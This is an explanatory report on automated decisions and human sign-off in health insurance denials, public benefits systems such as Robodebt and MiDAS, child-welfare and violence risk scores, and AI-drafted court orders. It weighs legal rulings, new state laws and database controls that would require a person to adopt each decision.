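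## Health insurers: coverage denials signed by doctors

Many American states require a doctor on a health insurer's staff, called a medical director, to review a case before the insurer can refuse, on medical grounds, to pay for care. Software now does much of the work before the doctor signs. Patients have sued Cigna and UnitedHealth, two of the largest insurers, over whether the doctors still make the decisions.

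### Where software enters

An insurer can review care at three points. In prior authorisation, it decides before a treatment whether to pay. In a continued-stay review, it decides how much longer to pay for someone already in a nursing home or similar facility. A refusal at either point may leave the patient without care. In claims review, the insurer decides after the treatment whether to pay, and a refusal leaves the patient with the bill.

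In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how insurers usually handled claims. Staff entered the claim, a nurse screened it and a medical director reviewed it. Former executives said processing a denial this way could cost a few hundred dollars, so insurers often found it cheaper to pay for an inexpensive test. Software can change this process by checking billing codes, estimating how long a patient will need care, or picking out requests for closer review.

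### Cigna's batches

Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", checks claims against a list of the tests and procedures that the company accepts for particular illnesses. If a claim's procedure isn't listed for its diagnosis, the software marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors saw no patient records and signed the denials in batches. One doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

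Internal documents showed that doctors signed more than 300,000 such denials over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards of the cases they had cleared.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received one of these denials for a 350-dollar blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. In its Medicare Advantage plans (private alternatives to the public Medicare programme), patients appealed about one in five refusals of prior authorisation and won about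 80 percent of those appeals, according to a congressional committee chair's figures, reported by ProPublica. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the 80 percent is weak evidence about the refusals that nobody challenged.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it had built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings and that the system automatically approves claims with correct diagnosis codes. It denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them, and said the reviews do not stop anyone from receiving care because they happen after treatment. In court, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the company argued that the lawsuits are based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when Cigna uses it.

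PxDx could both speed up approvals and produce denials in bulk. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. Until then, it had paid for the test without review, whatever the condition. Under PxDx, it would keep covering the test for some conditions and deny it for the rest. Cigna expected this to produce more than 17,800 new denials a year and save about $2.4 million. The savings came to roughly $135 per denial, less than the few hundred dollars a conventional denial could cost to process, so Cigna would probably have lost money on the denials if a nurse and a doctor had reviewed each claim. The cost of review had protected patients even when no reviewer caught a mistake, and batch signing removed that protection.

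Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, said it identified claims that the company had a right to deny, and that reviewing each one by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. His argument is reasonable where a plan excludes a test outright, but weaker for judgments of medical necessity, which can depend on facts not on the bill. Medicare and Medicaid also stop wrongly coded claims automatically, but ProPublica notes that their system does not reject claims on medical grounds.

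If the reports are accurate, the database constraints described earlier would have accepted every PxDx denial, because an authorised doctor had signed it. Better access controls would not have helped either, since nobody borrowed a login or bypassed the signature.

### What the court has decided about Cigna

The health plans in the Californian lawsuit promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because, even by the patients' account, doctors used PxDx. The judge rejected that reading in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), holding that an insurer has not done what the plan's wording plainly promises if an algorithm makes the decision and a medical director merely "pushes the button".

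The judge ruled on what the promise means, but the court has not found that Cigna broke it. At that stage, the judge assumes the allegations are true. The judge also dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits, mostly because they had not identified the plan terms that covered their care. Three of the six patients could not pursue their claims about PxDx. A Cigna medical officer testified that every PxDx denial comes with a separate letter and that the company had not sent one to these three patients, who offered no evidence contradicting this.

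Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Both sides asked the court to let the patients file, on 29 October, their request to represent a wider class of policyholders. Arguments over that request would continue into 2027 under both the existing timetable and the proposed one. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

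### UnitedHealth and the predicted discharge date

nH Predict is software that estimates when a patient will be ready to leave a nursing home. It belongs to naviHealth, which manages this kind of care for several insurers and was bought by UnitedHealth in 2020. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health news site, explain the method in an investigation reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. The software takes a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function, finds similar people in a database of six million earlier patients, and predicts a length of stay and a discharge date.

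The software predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days of care. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, which had hired naviHealth, stopped paying on day 17, when she could not dress herself or use the bathroom without help. A judge later called the decision "at best, speculative". The software predicted 15 days for Dolores Millam, who had broken her leg, and UnitedHealthcare stopped paying a few days after that. Her bill reached almost $40,000 before a judge ordered the insurer to pay.

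Two cases are too few to tell how often this happened, but STAT also reported that employees were under pressure to follow the algorithm. NaviHealth told case managers to keep nursing-home stays within 3 percent of the predicted days and later narrowed the margin to 1 percent, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT’s ‘Denied by AI’ series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). When employees argued that a patient needed longer, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm. STAT's entry for the Online Journalism Awards, *Denied by AI*, describes the 1 percent as an overall target and reports that employees who did not keep to the predictions risked dismissal. If a group of patients is predicted to need 1,000 days in total, such a target allows ten extra days to be shared among all those who recover slowly, unless others leave early.

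The company has consistently denied that nH Predict decides coverage. When the patients sued in November 2023, a spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but may not deny it. If a coordinator cannot establish that care is necessary, according to the memorandum, one of about 122 medical directors reviews the case individually, without relying on nH Predict. It adds that coordinators use the software to plan for discharge and to help set dates for reviewing a stay, but make the final choice of date themselves.

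Even on this account, the software can affect who loses coverage. Payment can end only after a review, so a patient reviewed on day 15 risks a denial earlier than one reviewed on day 25, even if the medical director judges both cases correctly and never sees the prediction. The records STAT obtained also cast doubt on the claim that medical directors don't rely on the software. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate in arguing that Walter no longer qualified. That was in 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, so it is weak evidence about later practice.

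A federal judge dismissed most of the lawsuit in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides such claims. The rest is a contract dispute over UnitedHealthcare's statement to members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, March 2026) required the company to hand over documents on staff incentives, on its internal AI review board, and on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions. The company did not have to hand over the source code. The order left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

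The same order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. UnitedHealthcare started using the software at the same time as naviHealth's staff and procedures, so the increase alone can't show which of them caused it.

UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies nearly all the allegations. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had set deadlines of 31 December 2026 for the patients' request to represent a class and December 2027 for the case to be ready for trial. Those dates may have moved since, because in a *Minute Entry* (2026) from 1 September the court extended one deadline and asked both sides to propose changes to the others.

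### What the new laws require

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120) took effect in January 2025. State law already required a licensed physician or other competent professional to make medical denials. The act also bars an AI system, algorithm "or other software tool" from denying, delaying or modifying care based on medical necessity, so an insurer gains little by arguing that its system isn't an algorithm. The professional must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The tool must also use information about the individual patient and may not rely solely on group data.

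Other states followed. Texas prohibits automated systems from making a denial "wholly or partly". Maryland's law resembles California's. Arizona requires a medical director to review each medical denial individually, exercise independent judgement and avoid relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Nebraska bars insurers from using an AI algorithm as the sole basis for a medical denial, a rule that might still allow a doctor to sign whatever the algorithm proposes.

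| Law | Human signature | Individual review | Technical control | How a regulator could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120, January 2025 | Yes | Yes, with the facts to consider | Limits on the tool's data | Inspect the tool and sample patient files |
| Texas SB 815, September 2025 | Not the act's focus | Not the act's focus | Ban on automated denials, with no set design | Audit the system and try to produce a denial without a reviewer |
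| Maryland HB 820, October 2025 | Required by older law | Tool must use individual data and not replace the provider's role | Limits on the tool's data | Compare insurers' reports of software use with their files |
| Nebraska LB 77, January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis | AI may not be the sole basis | None prescribed | Look for reasons in the file beyond the AI's output |
| Arizona HB 2175, July 2026 | Yes, by a medical director | Yes, with independent judgement | None prescribed | Compare signatures with records of who opened each file |

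A regulator can check for signatures with a single database query. Checking for individual review takes more work, because the regulator needs logs of which files the doctors opened and for how long. PxDx, as ProPublica described it, would pass the first check and fail the second. The Texas ban looks like the strictest rule but may be the hardest to apply, because if software flags a claim and a doctor reads the file and agrees, it is unclear whether the software "partly" made the denial.

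None of these laws requires insurers to build software that blocks a denial until a doctor has opened the file. An insurer could try to comply through training and audit alone. State laws also generally do not apply to Medicare Advantage or employers' self-funded health plans, so SB 1120 would not have protected Millam even if she had lived in California. Under Medicare's 2024 guidance for Medicare Advantage plans, an algorithm may help predict a length of stay, but an insurer may not end coverage on the prediction alone and must first reassess the patient.

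### Medicare's own experiment

Traditional Medicare largely avoided prior authorisation until January 2026, when it began a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that the pilot covers 13 services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to help assess requests, but only a licensed clinician can refuse one. A provider who does not request authorisation faces a review before Medicare pays.

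Medicare pays the companies a share of what it saves when they prevent care it considers wasteful, adjusted for the quality of their work. The companies therefore gain from refusals, and the clinicians who must sign the refusals work for them. The 2012 settlement over foreclosure documents dealt with a similar incentive by banning volume-based pay.

Many of the early complaints concern delay. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, used to drive two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for an injection for back pain. In February he learned on arrival that he now needed approval first. He got the injection about a month later, after ten hours on the road in total, and his clinic then asked him to come in again to fill out a form. Doctors and patients told Tahir that the pilot was "horrendous" and full of red tape. Federal health officials say prior authorisation can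 reduce fraud and contain costs. The Trump administration says it chose these services because they are prone to fraud or misuse, and that the pilot should also protect patients from unsafe care. We can't tell from individual complaints how common the delays are. But the rule that a clinician must sign refusals didn't help Curry, because his injection was delayed and never refused.

### Gates that guard only denials

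In WISeR, in UnitedHealth's account of its procedures and in most of the state laws, a person must make denials but software may be free to approve. This arrangement, an *asymmetric gate*, departs from the adoption rule because an approval can bind the insurer without anyone adopting it. The reasoning is that a wrong denial can deprive patients of treatment, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money, though it can also harm patients if the treatment is unsafe. The insurer also controls the software and can correct it if it approves too much. Doctors can then spend their time on possible denials.

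The gate needs a careful definition of a denial. An insurer's database might contain this constraint:

```sql
CHECK (outcome = 'approve' OR adoption_id IS NOT NULL)
```

If a nursing home asks for 30 days and the software grants 14, the database records an approval and no doctor has to look. California's law covers this case with the word "modify". A better constraint compares what the insurer grants with what the provider requested:

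```sql
CHECK (days_covered >= days_requested
       OR adoption_id IS NOT NULL)
```

A request could still wait for weeks, because while `days_covered` is empty, the comparison is neither true nor false, and SQL accepts the row. In the benefits office, letting an overdue proposal take effect would take money from a claimant, but an insurer has the safer option of approving the request automatically when the deadline passes. Michigan already treats a prior authorisation request as granted if the insurer does not respond in time. Automatic approval means the insurer will pay for some unnecessary care, but it also gives the insurer a reason to answer promptly.

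An asymmetric gate could make habituation worse, because medical directors see only the cases that software or a coordinator has failed to approve. If most of those cases should be denied, a doctor may soon sign every denial. An insurer could detect doctors who sign without reading the files by using seeded cases, here requests that clearly meet the coverage criteria but reach the doctor as proposed denials.

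## Public benefits and protection services: outputs that act before anyone decides

At Cigna, a doctor signed each denial, however briefly, but benefits agencies in Australia and Michigan collected money based on findings that no official had signed. Officials in Poland and Spain made the final decisions but rarely disagreed with the software. Hotline workers in one American county disagreed with their software more often when it was wrong. Most of these systems did not use machine learning.

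| System | What it produces | Type of software | What officials did with the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Debts for overpaid benefits | Fixed rules | Nothing at first; a manual step from 2017 |
| MiDAS, Michigan | Findings of unemployment fraud | Fixed rules | Nothing in about two thirds of the findings the state later reviewed |
| Profiling of unemployed people, Poland | A category that limits the help on offer | Fixed points formula | Changed fewer than 1 in 100 |
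| VioGén, Spain | Risk of further violence by a partner | Fixed formula based on earlier cases | Kept about 95% |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Pennsylvania | Risk score for calls about children | Model trained on past cases | Often departed from it |
| Childcare benefit checks, Netherlands | Selection of applications for checking | Model trained on past cases | Examined the selected files |
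| Avola, Netherlands | Advice on eligibility for welfare | Fixed rules | Had the final say; nobody has published a refusal rate |

### How a yearly wage became a debt

People on Australian income support reported their earnings every fortnight, while employers reported wages to the tax office for a whole year or another period they specified. The Department of Human Services had long compared the two sets of reports. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), staff used to review about 20,000 of the most suspicious discrepancies a year. They checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not resolve the discrepancy, required the employer to give details.

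Robodebt, which began with pilots in 2015, replaced most of that work with software. The plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. The department asked each recipient to explain the discrepancy online. If they did not reply, could not explain it or confirmed the employer's total, the software spread the wages evenly over the fortnights in the period. The software recorded an overpayment wherever the average exceeded the income the rules allowed. The department then deducted money from current benefits, sent debt collectors or took tax refunds, and it could add a 10 percent penalty.

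Suppose a woman earns 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year and nothing in the second, when she claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. Averaging her annual income over 26 fortnights assigns 1,000 dollars to each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If benefits fall only when income exceeds 300 dollars a fortnight, the software calculates an overpayment for all 13. The law based entitlement on what she actually earned in each fortnight, so she owes nothing.

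Debts usually arose because people did not respond to the department. About 60 percent of the people in the pilot did not respond (Attorney-General's Department, *Summary of the report*). Some had moved house since the years in question, and the department had deliberately left its compliance team's telephone number out of the letters. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

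AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts in this phase. In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, a lawyer summed up the Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". A database that rejected debts without an adoption record, like the one in the worked schema, would have stopped these debts.

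In 2017 the department did begin requiring a person to complete a manual step before the software could calculate a debt by averaging, but the scheme continued for more than two years. The Australian Government cited figures of 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 in the two later phases, so about four fifths took place after the change. Not every review led to a debt, and the department suspended averaging for some cases during 2017. However, the manual step could not make a debt lawful when the official had to apply an unlawful formula.

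A constraint on evidence would have been more useful than one on signatures. The database could have required a source for the income in each fortnight:

```sql
income_source text NOT NULL
  CHECK (income_source IN ('payslip', 'employer fortnightly record'))
```

This would have rejected the woman's debt even if an official had approved it, as long as staff did not label averaged figures as payslips. It would also have removed most of the expected savings, so the department would probably not have installed it. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The submission to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely said that the method for assessing income would not change.

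External audit did not stop the scheme either. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the system complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found that Serena Wilson, a senior official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled colleagues in a second department while they prepared the Cabinet submission. It classed both officials' actions as serious corrupt conduct and cleared four other people of corruption. Robodebt is therefore poor evidence for relying on audit, but it does not clearly support software controls, because the same managers would have decided what the software checked. A rule about what evidence a debt required would have needed protection from them, such as a law voiding any debt raised without fortnightly records.

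### Michigan's automatic findings of fraud

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020) describes how the software flagged a discrepancy, generated a questionnaire, made a determination and started collection, which could include seizing tax refunds and wages.

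An earlier appeal opinion, reproduced by vLex, gives the claimants' account of the questionnaire. It asked why they had believed they were entitled to benefits and listed "I needed the money" as a possible answer. The form did not explain why the agency suspected them. If they did not respond within ten days, the software generated a finding that they had intentionally misrepresented or concealed information. The Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a later ruling in the same dispute, confirms that failing to return the questionnaire or giving certain answers led to a fraud finding.

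The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives separate results for findings made by the computer alone and for cases the computer had passed to an investigator.

| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
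| Computer, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The 93 percent error rate given in many accounts of MiDAS comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. The 85 percent figure also needs qualifying, because the agency said that in most of the reversed cases people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. They might have had to repay the money, but the software had no basis for treating them as fraudsters.

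The database would have stopped most of these fraud findings if it had required each one to have a named adjudicator and evidence of intent other than an unanswered form. The collection system could also have checked for both before taking any money. It had time to do so. According to a 2023 opinion reproduced by FindLaw, a finding became final if nobody protested within 30 days, but the claimants who sued lost money only months or years later.

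The 44 percent reversal rate is a reason not to expect too much from having an adjudicator's name on a determination. It does not measure how much the investigators helped, because the agency may have sent them different kinds of cases. But in an interim count of this group, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72 percent of the reversals to the practice of averaging wages over a whole quarter and inferring that people had worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. Investigators and software therefore both made the mistake behind Robodebt, and only weekly figures from the employer could correct it.

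Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency ended automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and left fraud decisions to trained staff. According to Kohl, a law professor, US Labor Department guidance bars states from making fraud determinations without human review. In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) recounts that some of them had by then lost their homes or gone bankrupt, which a refund could not undo.

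### Officials who could refuse but rarely did

From 2014, software in Polish job centres scored unemployed people's answers to a computer-based interview and sorted them into three categories, which determined the kinds of help they could receive. People in the third category, those rated furthest from employment, had access to very little. Clerks could change the category, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Researchers attributed this to lack of time, fear of questions from supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018 because the government had set its criteria by regulation instead of by statute, and the government abolished it the following year.

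Police in Spain use software called VioGén to assess the risk that someone who has reported violence by a partner will be attacked again. An officer fills in a questionnaire about the violence, the suspect and the victim, and the software proposes a risk level that determines the protection the victim receives. Officers can raise the level, but a 2022 external audit by Eticas, a group that examines algorithms, reported that they kept the proposed level in about 95 percent of cases. Eticas did not have full access to the system or its data.

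In 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published a brief on human oversight of automated decisions. It warned against assuming that a person's presence makes a system safe, since the person also needs the time, information and authority to intervene. The Polish clerks had formal authority, but they seem to have lacked the time and doubted that their supervisors would support them.

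A low refusal rate can have other explanations. Clerks and police officers enter the answers from which the software calculates its result. A clerk who thinks somebody belongs in a different category may record an ambiguous answer so that the software produces that category, and the statistics will then show no refusal. Automation bias may also affect some officers, while others may have checked the case and agreed.

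Officials may also accept outputs they believe are wrong in order to save their refusals for worse cases. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a caseworker who can depart from a standard rule only a limited number of times, because managers or scarce places constrain her. Suppose she has τ cases left, including the present one, and k overrides. If V is the best total welfare she can expect to achieve from a given position, she should override now only if the gain Δ satisfies

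Δ ≥ V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1)

The right-hand side is the value of keeping the override for later. With two cases and one override left, this is the average gain she expects from overriding in the second case. If she expects that gain to be five extra weeks of stable housing, and overriding now would gain only three, she accepts a recommendation she thinks is wrong.

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis. Caseworkers departed from the usual assignment more often when places became free, on Mondays, and early in the financial year. The evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers had to infer the usual rule from past assignments, and staffing and intake schedules could explain the timing. Nobody seems to have tested the model in Poland or Spain. The model still suggests a practical remedy. If the benefits office wants to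 learn what its caseworkers think, it could let them record disagreement without justifying it to a supervisor each time.

### Call workers who noticed wrong scores

Workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since 2016, a model trained on past cases has given them a score from 1 to 20 that estimates how likely the county is to remove the child from home within two years. The score does not determine whether anyone has harmed the child, and the worker also has the caller's account and the family's records.

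For some time, a software fault miscalculated some of the model's inputs, so workers saw wrong scores for some calls. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Decisions had generally moved closer to the tool's scores after the county introduced it, so workers were not simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong.

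This is some of the best evidence that adoption can catch errors in practice, because the fault arose in real work rather than being planted to test the staff. However, the errors were not random, the study covers one county, and departing from a wrong score does not guarantee the right decision for the child. The workers probably did well because they had information that did not depend on the score, which Cigna's medical directors reportedly lacked when they signed in batches.

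*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) found that the workers' judgement at the same hotline also reduced racial disparity. The gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases the county investigated was 9 percentage points, but would have been 20 had the county followed the algorithm alone.

For the highest scores, the county's policy is to investigate unless a supervisor approves an exception. This is weaker than the adoption rule because the score sets the default and people have to act to prevent an investigation. The county has a reason for this policy, since overlooking a child in danger can be fatal, but an unnecessary investigation also harms a family. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers were less likely to follow wrong scores even where they needed a supervisor's approval to depart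 from them. The approval requirement therefore did not eliminate disagreement, although it may have discouraged some.

### Harm before the final decision

Even after automatic fraud findings ended, people in Michigan could still go unpaid while the agency investigated them. A state audit reported by Michigan Capitol Confidential found that, as of December 2022, the agency had made no payments related to nearly 80 percent of its roughly 800,000 open fraud investigations. Many of those claims may have been fraudulent, so the figure does not show how much money the agency wrongly withheld. But a genuine claimant among them could go without income even though nobody had decided against her.

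The adoption rule covers a flag that stops payments, but software that checks only final decisions will miss the suspension. In the invented benefits office, a suspension might be a single entry in the payment system, with no row in the decision table. The office could require an adoption for each suspension. If it needs to stop suspicious payments faster than caseworkers can review them, it could let the software hold a payment for two days, then automatically release it to the claimant unless a caseworker has adopted the suspension.

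Recovering a debt during a dispute has a similar effect. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency not start or continue recovering a debt while someone is reviewing or disputing it, unless legislation expressly allows this. Software could enforce this by checking for an open dispute before each deduction. The Commission also called for a consistent legal framework for automation and a body to audit automated decisions. The government accepted the Commission's recommendations, some only in principle, but an opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) said in April that nothing had changed on the framework or the audit body. It also said that people who challenge certain automated assessments can at best have the system run again, because reviewers may not substitute their own decision.

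Selection for investigation can do harm even if officials decide every selected case correctly. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay large sums. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model that scored applications for the risk of error or fraud and used nationality as a factor. An official examined the high-scoring applications by hand but received no explanation of the score. Parents could lose their payments during the investigation.

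The model caused only part of the damage. Investigators also targeted whole childcare agencies and their customers, and officials applied an all-or-nothing rule under which a small mistake could cost parents a full year's benefit. A check for adoption would not have blocked either practice, because officials had chosen both.

Suppose a model selects parents for investigation from two groups of 1,000, each including 100 parents who have made the same mistake. It sends 500 parents from the first group and 50 from the second to officials, who judge every file correctly. The officials find about 50 mistakes in the first group and 5 in the second. Every repayment order is justified, but parents in the first group are ten times as likely to receive one. About 450 blameless families in that group are also investigated, compared with 45 in the other. An auditor who examined only the final decisions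 would find no errors. To detect the difference, the tax authority would have to record every selection and check some files at random.

Errors can also enter through the data that software reads before an official sees the case. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studied Avola, a tool that applies welfare law as fixed rules in a Dutch municipality. The caseworker makes the final decision. In one of the study's scenarios, the tool relies on an outdated entry in a government database and advises against paying benefits. The caseworker trusts the tool because it "simply" applies the law, and an eligible person receives no benefits. One participant suggested that caseworkers might hesitate to disagree with the tool because they have to justify doing so in writing, and quality-control staff check their reasons.

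These scenarios are hypothetical. The study drew on eight participants, none of them a caseworker, and did not find that Avola had wrongly denied anyone benefits. It did find that the municipality would have had difficulty telling if it had. The municipality's impact assessment did not track error rates and described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. Complaints go back to the caseworker responsible for the file, so ten people could complain to ten caseworkers about the same outdated database without anyone connecting the complaints. The municipality could record the data source behind each corrected decision and look for sources that recur.

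Cases the model never flags leave even less of a record. In 2024 the New York Times reported on a Spanish judicial review of the killings of 98 women by current or former partners. VioGén had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. Most women in the system receive low ratings, and some of them would be killed even if the ratings were accurate, so this figure alone does not prove that the formula is bad. But a low rating can mean less protection and less reason for anyone to review the case. A rule requiring officers to adopt every high rating would not have helped those 55 women.

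The benefits office could have caseworkers check a random sample of the files its model does not flag, to look for underpaid claimants the model missed. If they checked 400 files and found 12 underpaid claimants, the office could estimate that about 3 percent of the claimants in the other unflagged files were also owed money.

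## Courts: drafts, risk scores and signed orders

Courts had a procedure for adopting orders long before they had software. A judge considers both sides' arguments, decides, gives reasons and signs an order, and court staff enter it on the docket, the official record of the case. In 2025 two American federal courts entered orders that had been produced with the help of AI and had not been through the whole procedure.

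### Two orders that went out as drafts

The orders contained misquotations and referred to parties who weren't in the cases, as FedScoop reported. Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked the two judges in October whether they or their staff had used AI. Neals (2025) and Wingate (2025) answered in letters to the Administrative Office of the US Courts, which passed them on to Grassley.

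| | Judge Neals, New Jersey | Judge Wingate, Mississippi |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Investors' lawsuit over the drug company CorMedix | State law restricting diversity programmes in schools and universities |
| Use of AI | An intern did legal research with ChatGPT | A law clerk drafted with Perplexity |
| Draft entered on the docket | 30 June 2025 | 20 July 2025 |
| Who pointed out the errors | Defence lawyers, on 22 July | The defendants; the court replaced the order on 23 July |
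| What the judge changed | Put the ban on generative AI in writing and strengthened the review of drafts | A second clerk reviews every draft; staff print the cited cases and attach them |

Both judges wrote that their staff normally put every draft through several levels of review, including a citation check, before it goes on the docket. In each case, an early draft skipped that review. The review was a rule of the judge's office, and neither judge mentioned in the letter any software that could have blocked an unreviewed draft or explained who sent the draft to the docket.

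Neals had also banned his staff from using generative AI for research or drafting, but only orally. The intern broke that ban and a similar rule at the intern's law school. Putting the ban in writing removes one excuse for breaking it but doesn't prevent an intern from doing so.

Neals blamed "human error" and Wingate "a lapse in human oversight". Those explanations of how the drafts got out seem fair, since a draft full of an intern's own mistakes could have gone out the same way. AI may still have made the slip harder to notice, because chatbot text tends to look finished, while an intern's early draft often has gaps and notes in the margin.

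Wingate's new printing rule catches invented cases even if the clerk suspects nothing, because staff must print each cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and nobody can print a case that doesn't exist. An invented quotation from a real case would get through unless somebody read the printout. Neither judge describes a change to the docketing step, so a clerk could still upload the wrong file. A filing system could prevent that by accepting an order only if its content hash matched that of the file the judge approved. The check would have to be quick to use, because courts sometimes need orders urgently. Wingate's temporary order, which paused enforcement of the state law, went out on a Sunday.

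It is less clear whether Wingate's order was an unadopted decision. He wrote that the mistakes did not affect the core legal reasoning or the ultimate judgment, so he may already have decided to pause the law but not approved the text. The benefits office's version of the adoption rule would still have blocked the order, because the office's database compares the exact content.

In both cases the opposing lawyers found the errors. Courts are unusually good at catching mistakes after the fact, because the losing side has a strong reason to read every line and often has a lawyer to help. Even so, Neals's draft stayed on the docket for more than three weeks. A benefits claimant who loses 115 euros a month also has a strong reason to check the decision, but seldom has a lawyer.

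The two judges then removed the drafts from public view so that nobody would cite them, though the clerks' offices kept copies. Grassley had asked the judges to put the originals back on the docket, according to MeriTalk. A docket could instead keep such a draft visible and mark it "entered in error", as the FHIR standard allows for health records, so that readers would be warned but could still see what had happened.

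### Guidance for judges

The Administrative Office of the US Courts (2025) sent interim guidance on AI to all federal judges and their staff on 31 July, days after the two withdrawals. The office warns against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases, recommends that users independently verify all AI output, and reminds them that they are accountable for the result. It describes the guidance as "general, non-technical suggestions". Guidance for judges in England and Wales, updated in October 2025, also makes them personally responsible for material produced in their name. Both are forms of policy enforcement and do not change the software.

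In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, the trial judge signed an order, apparently drafted by the husband's lawyer, that relied on cases that do not exist. The state's Court of Appeals vacated the order on 30 June 2025. A stricter docket that required the judge's approval would not have stopped the order, because the judge had signed it. Software that checked every citation against a case database would have done more, because it could have detected that the cases did not exist.

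### Scores that judges may refuse

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial and on what conditions. Many courts give the judge a risk score that a formula calculates from facts such as the defendant's age, past convictions and missed court dates. The score estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a hearing or be arrested again. It is a recommendation because the judge may refuse to follow it.

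In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a risk score when sentencing a man, although the company that developed the scoring method kept it secret. The court held that the score may not determine the sentence and that the judge must explain which other factors support the sentence.

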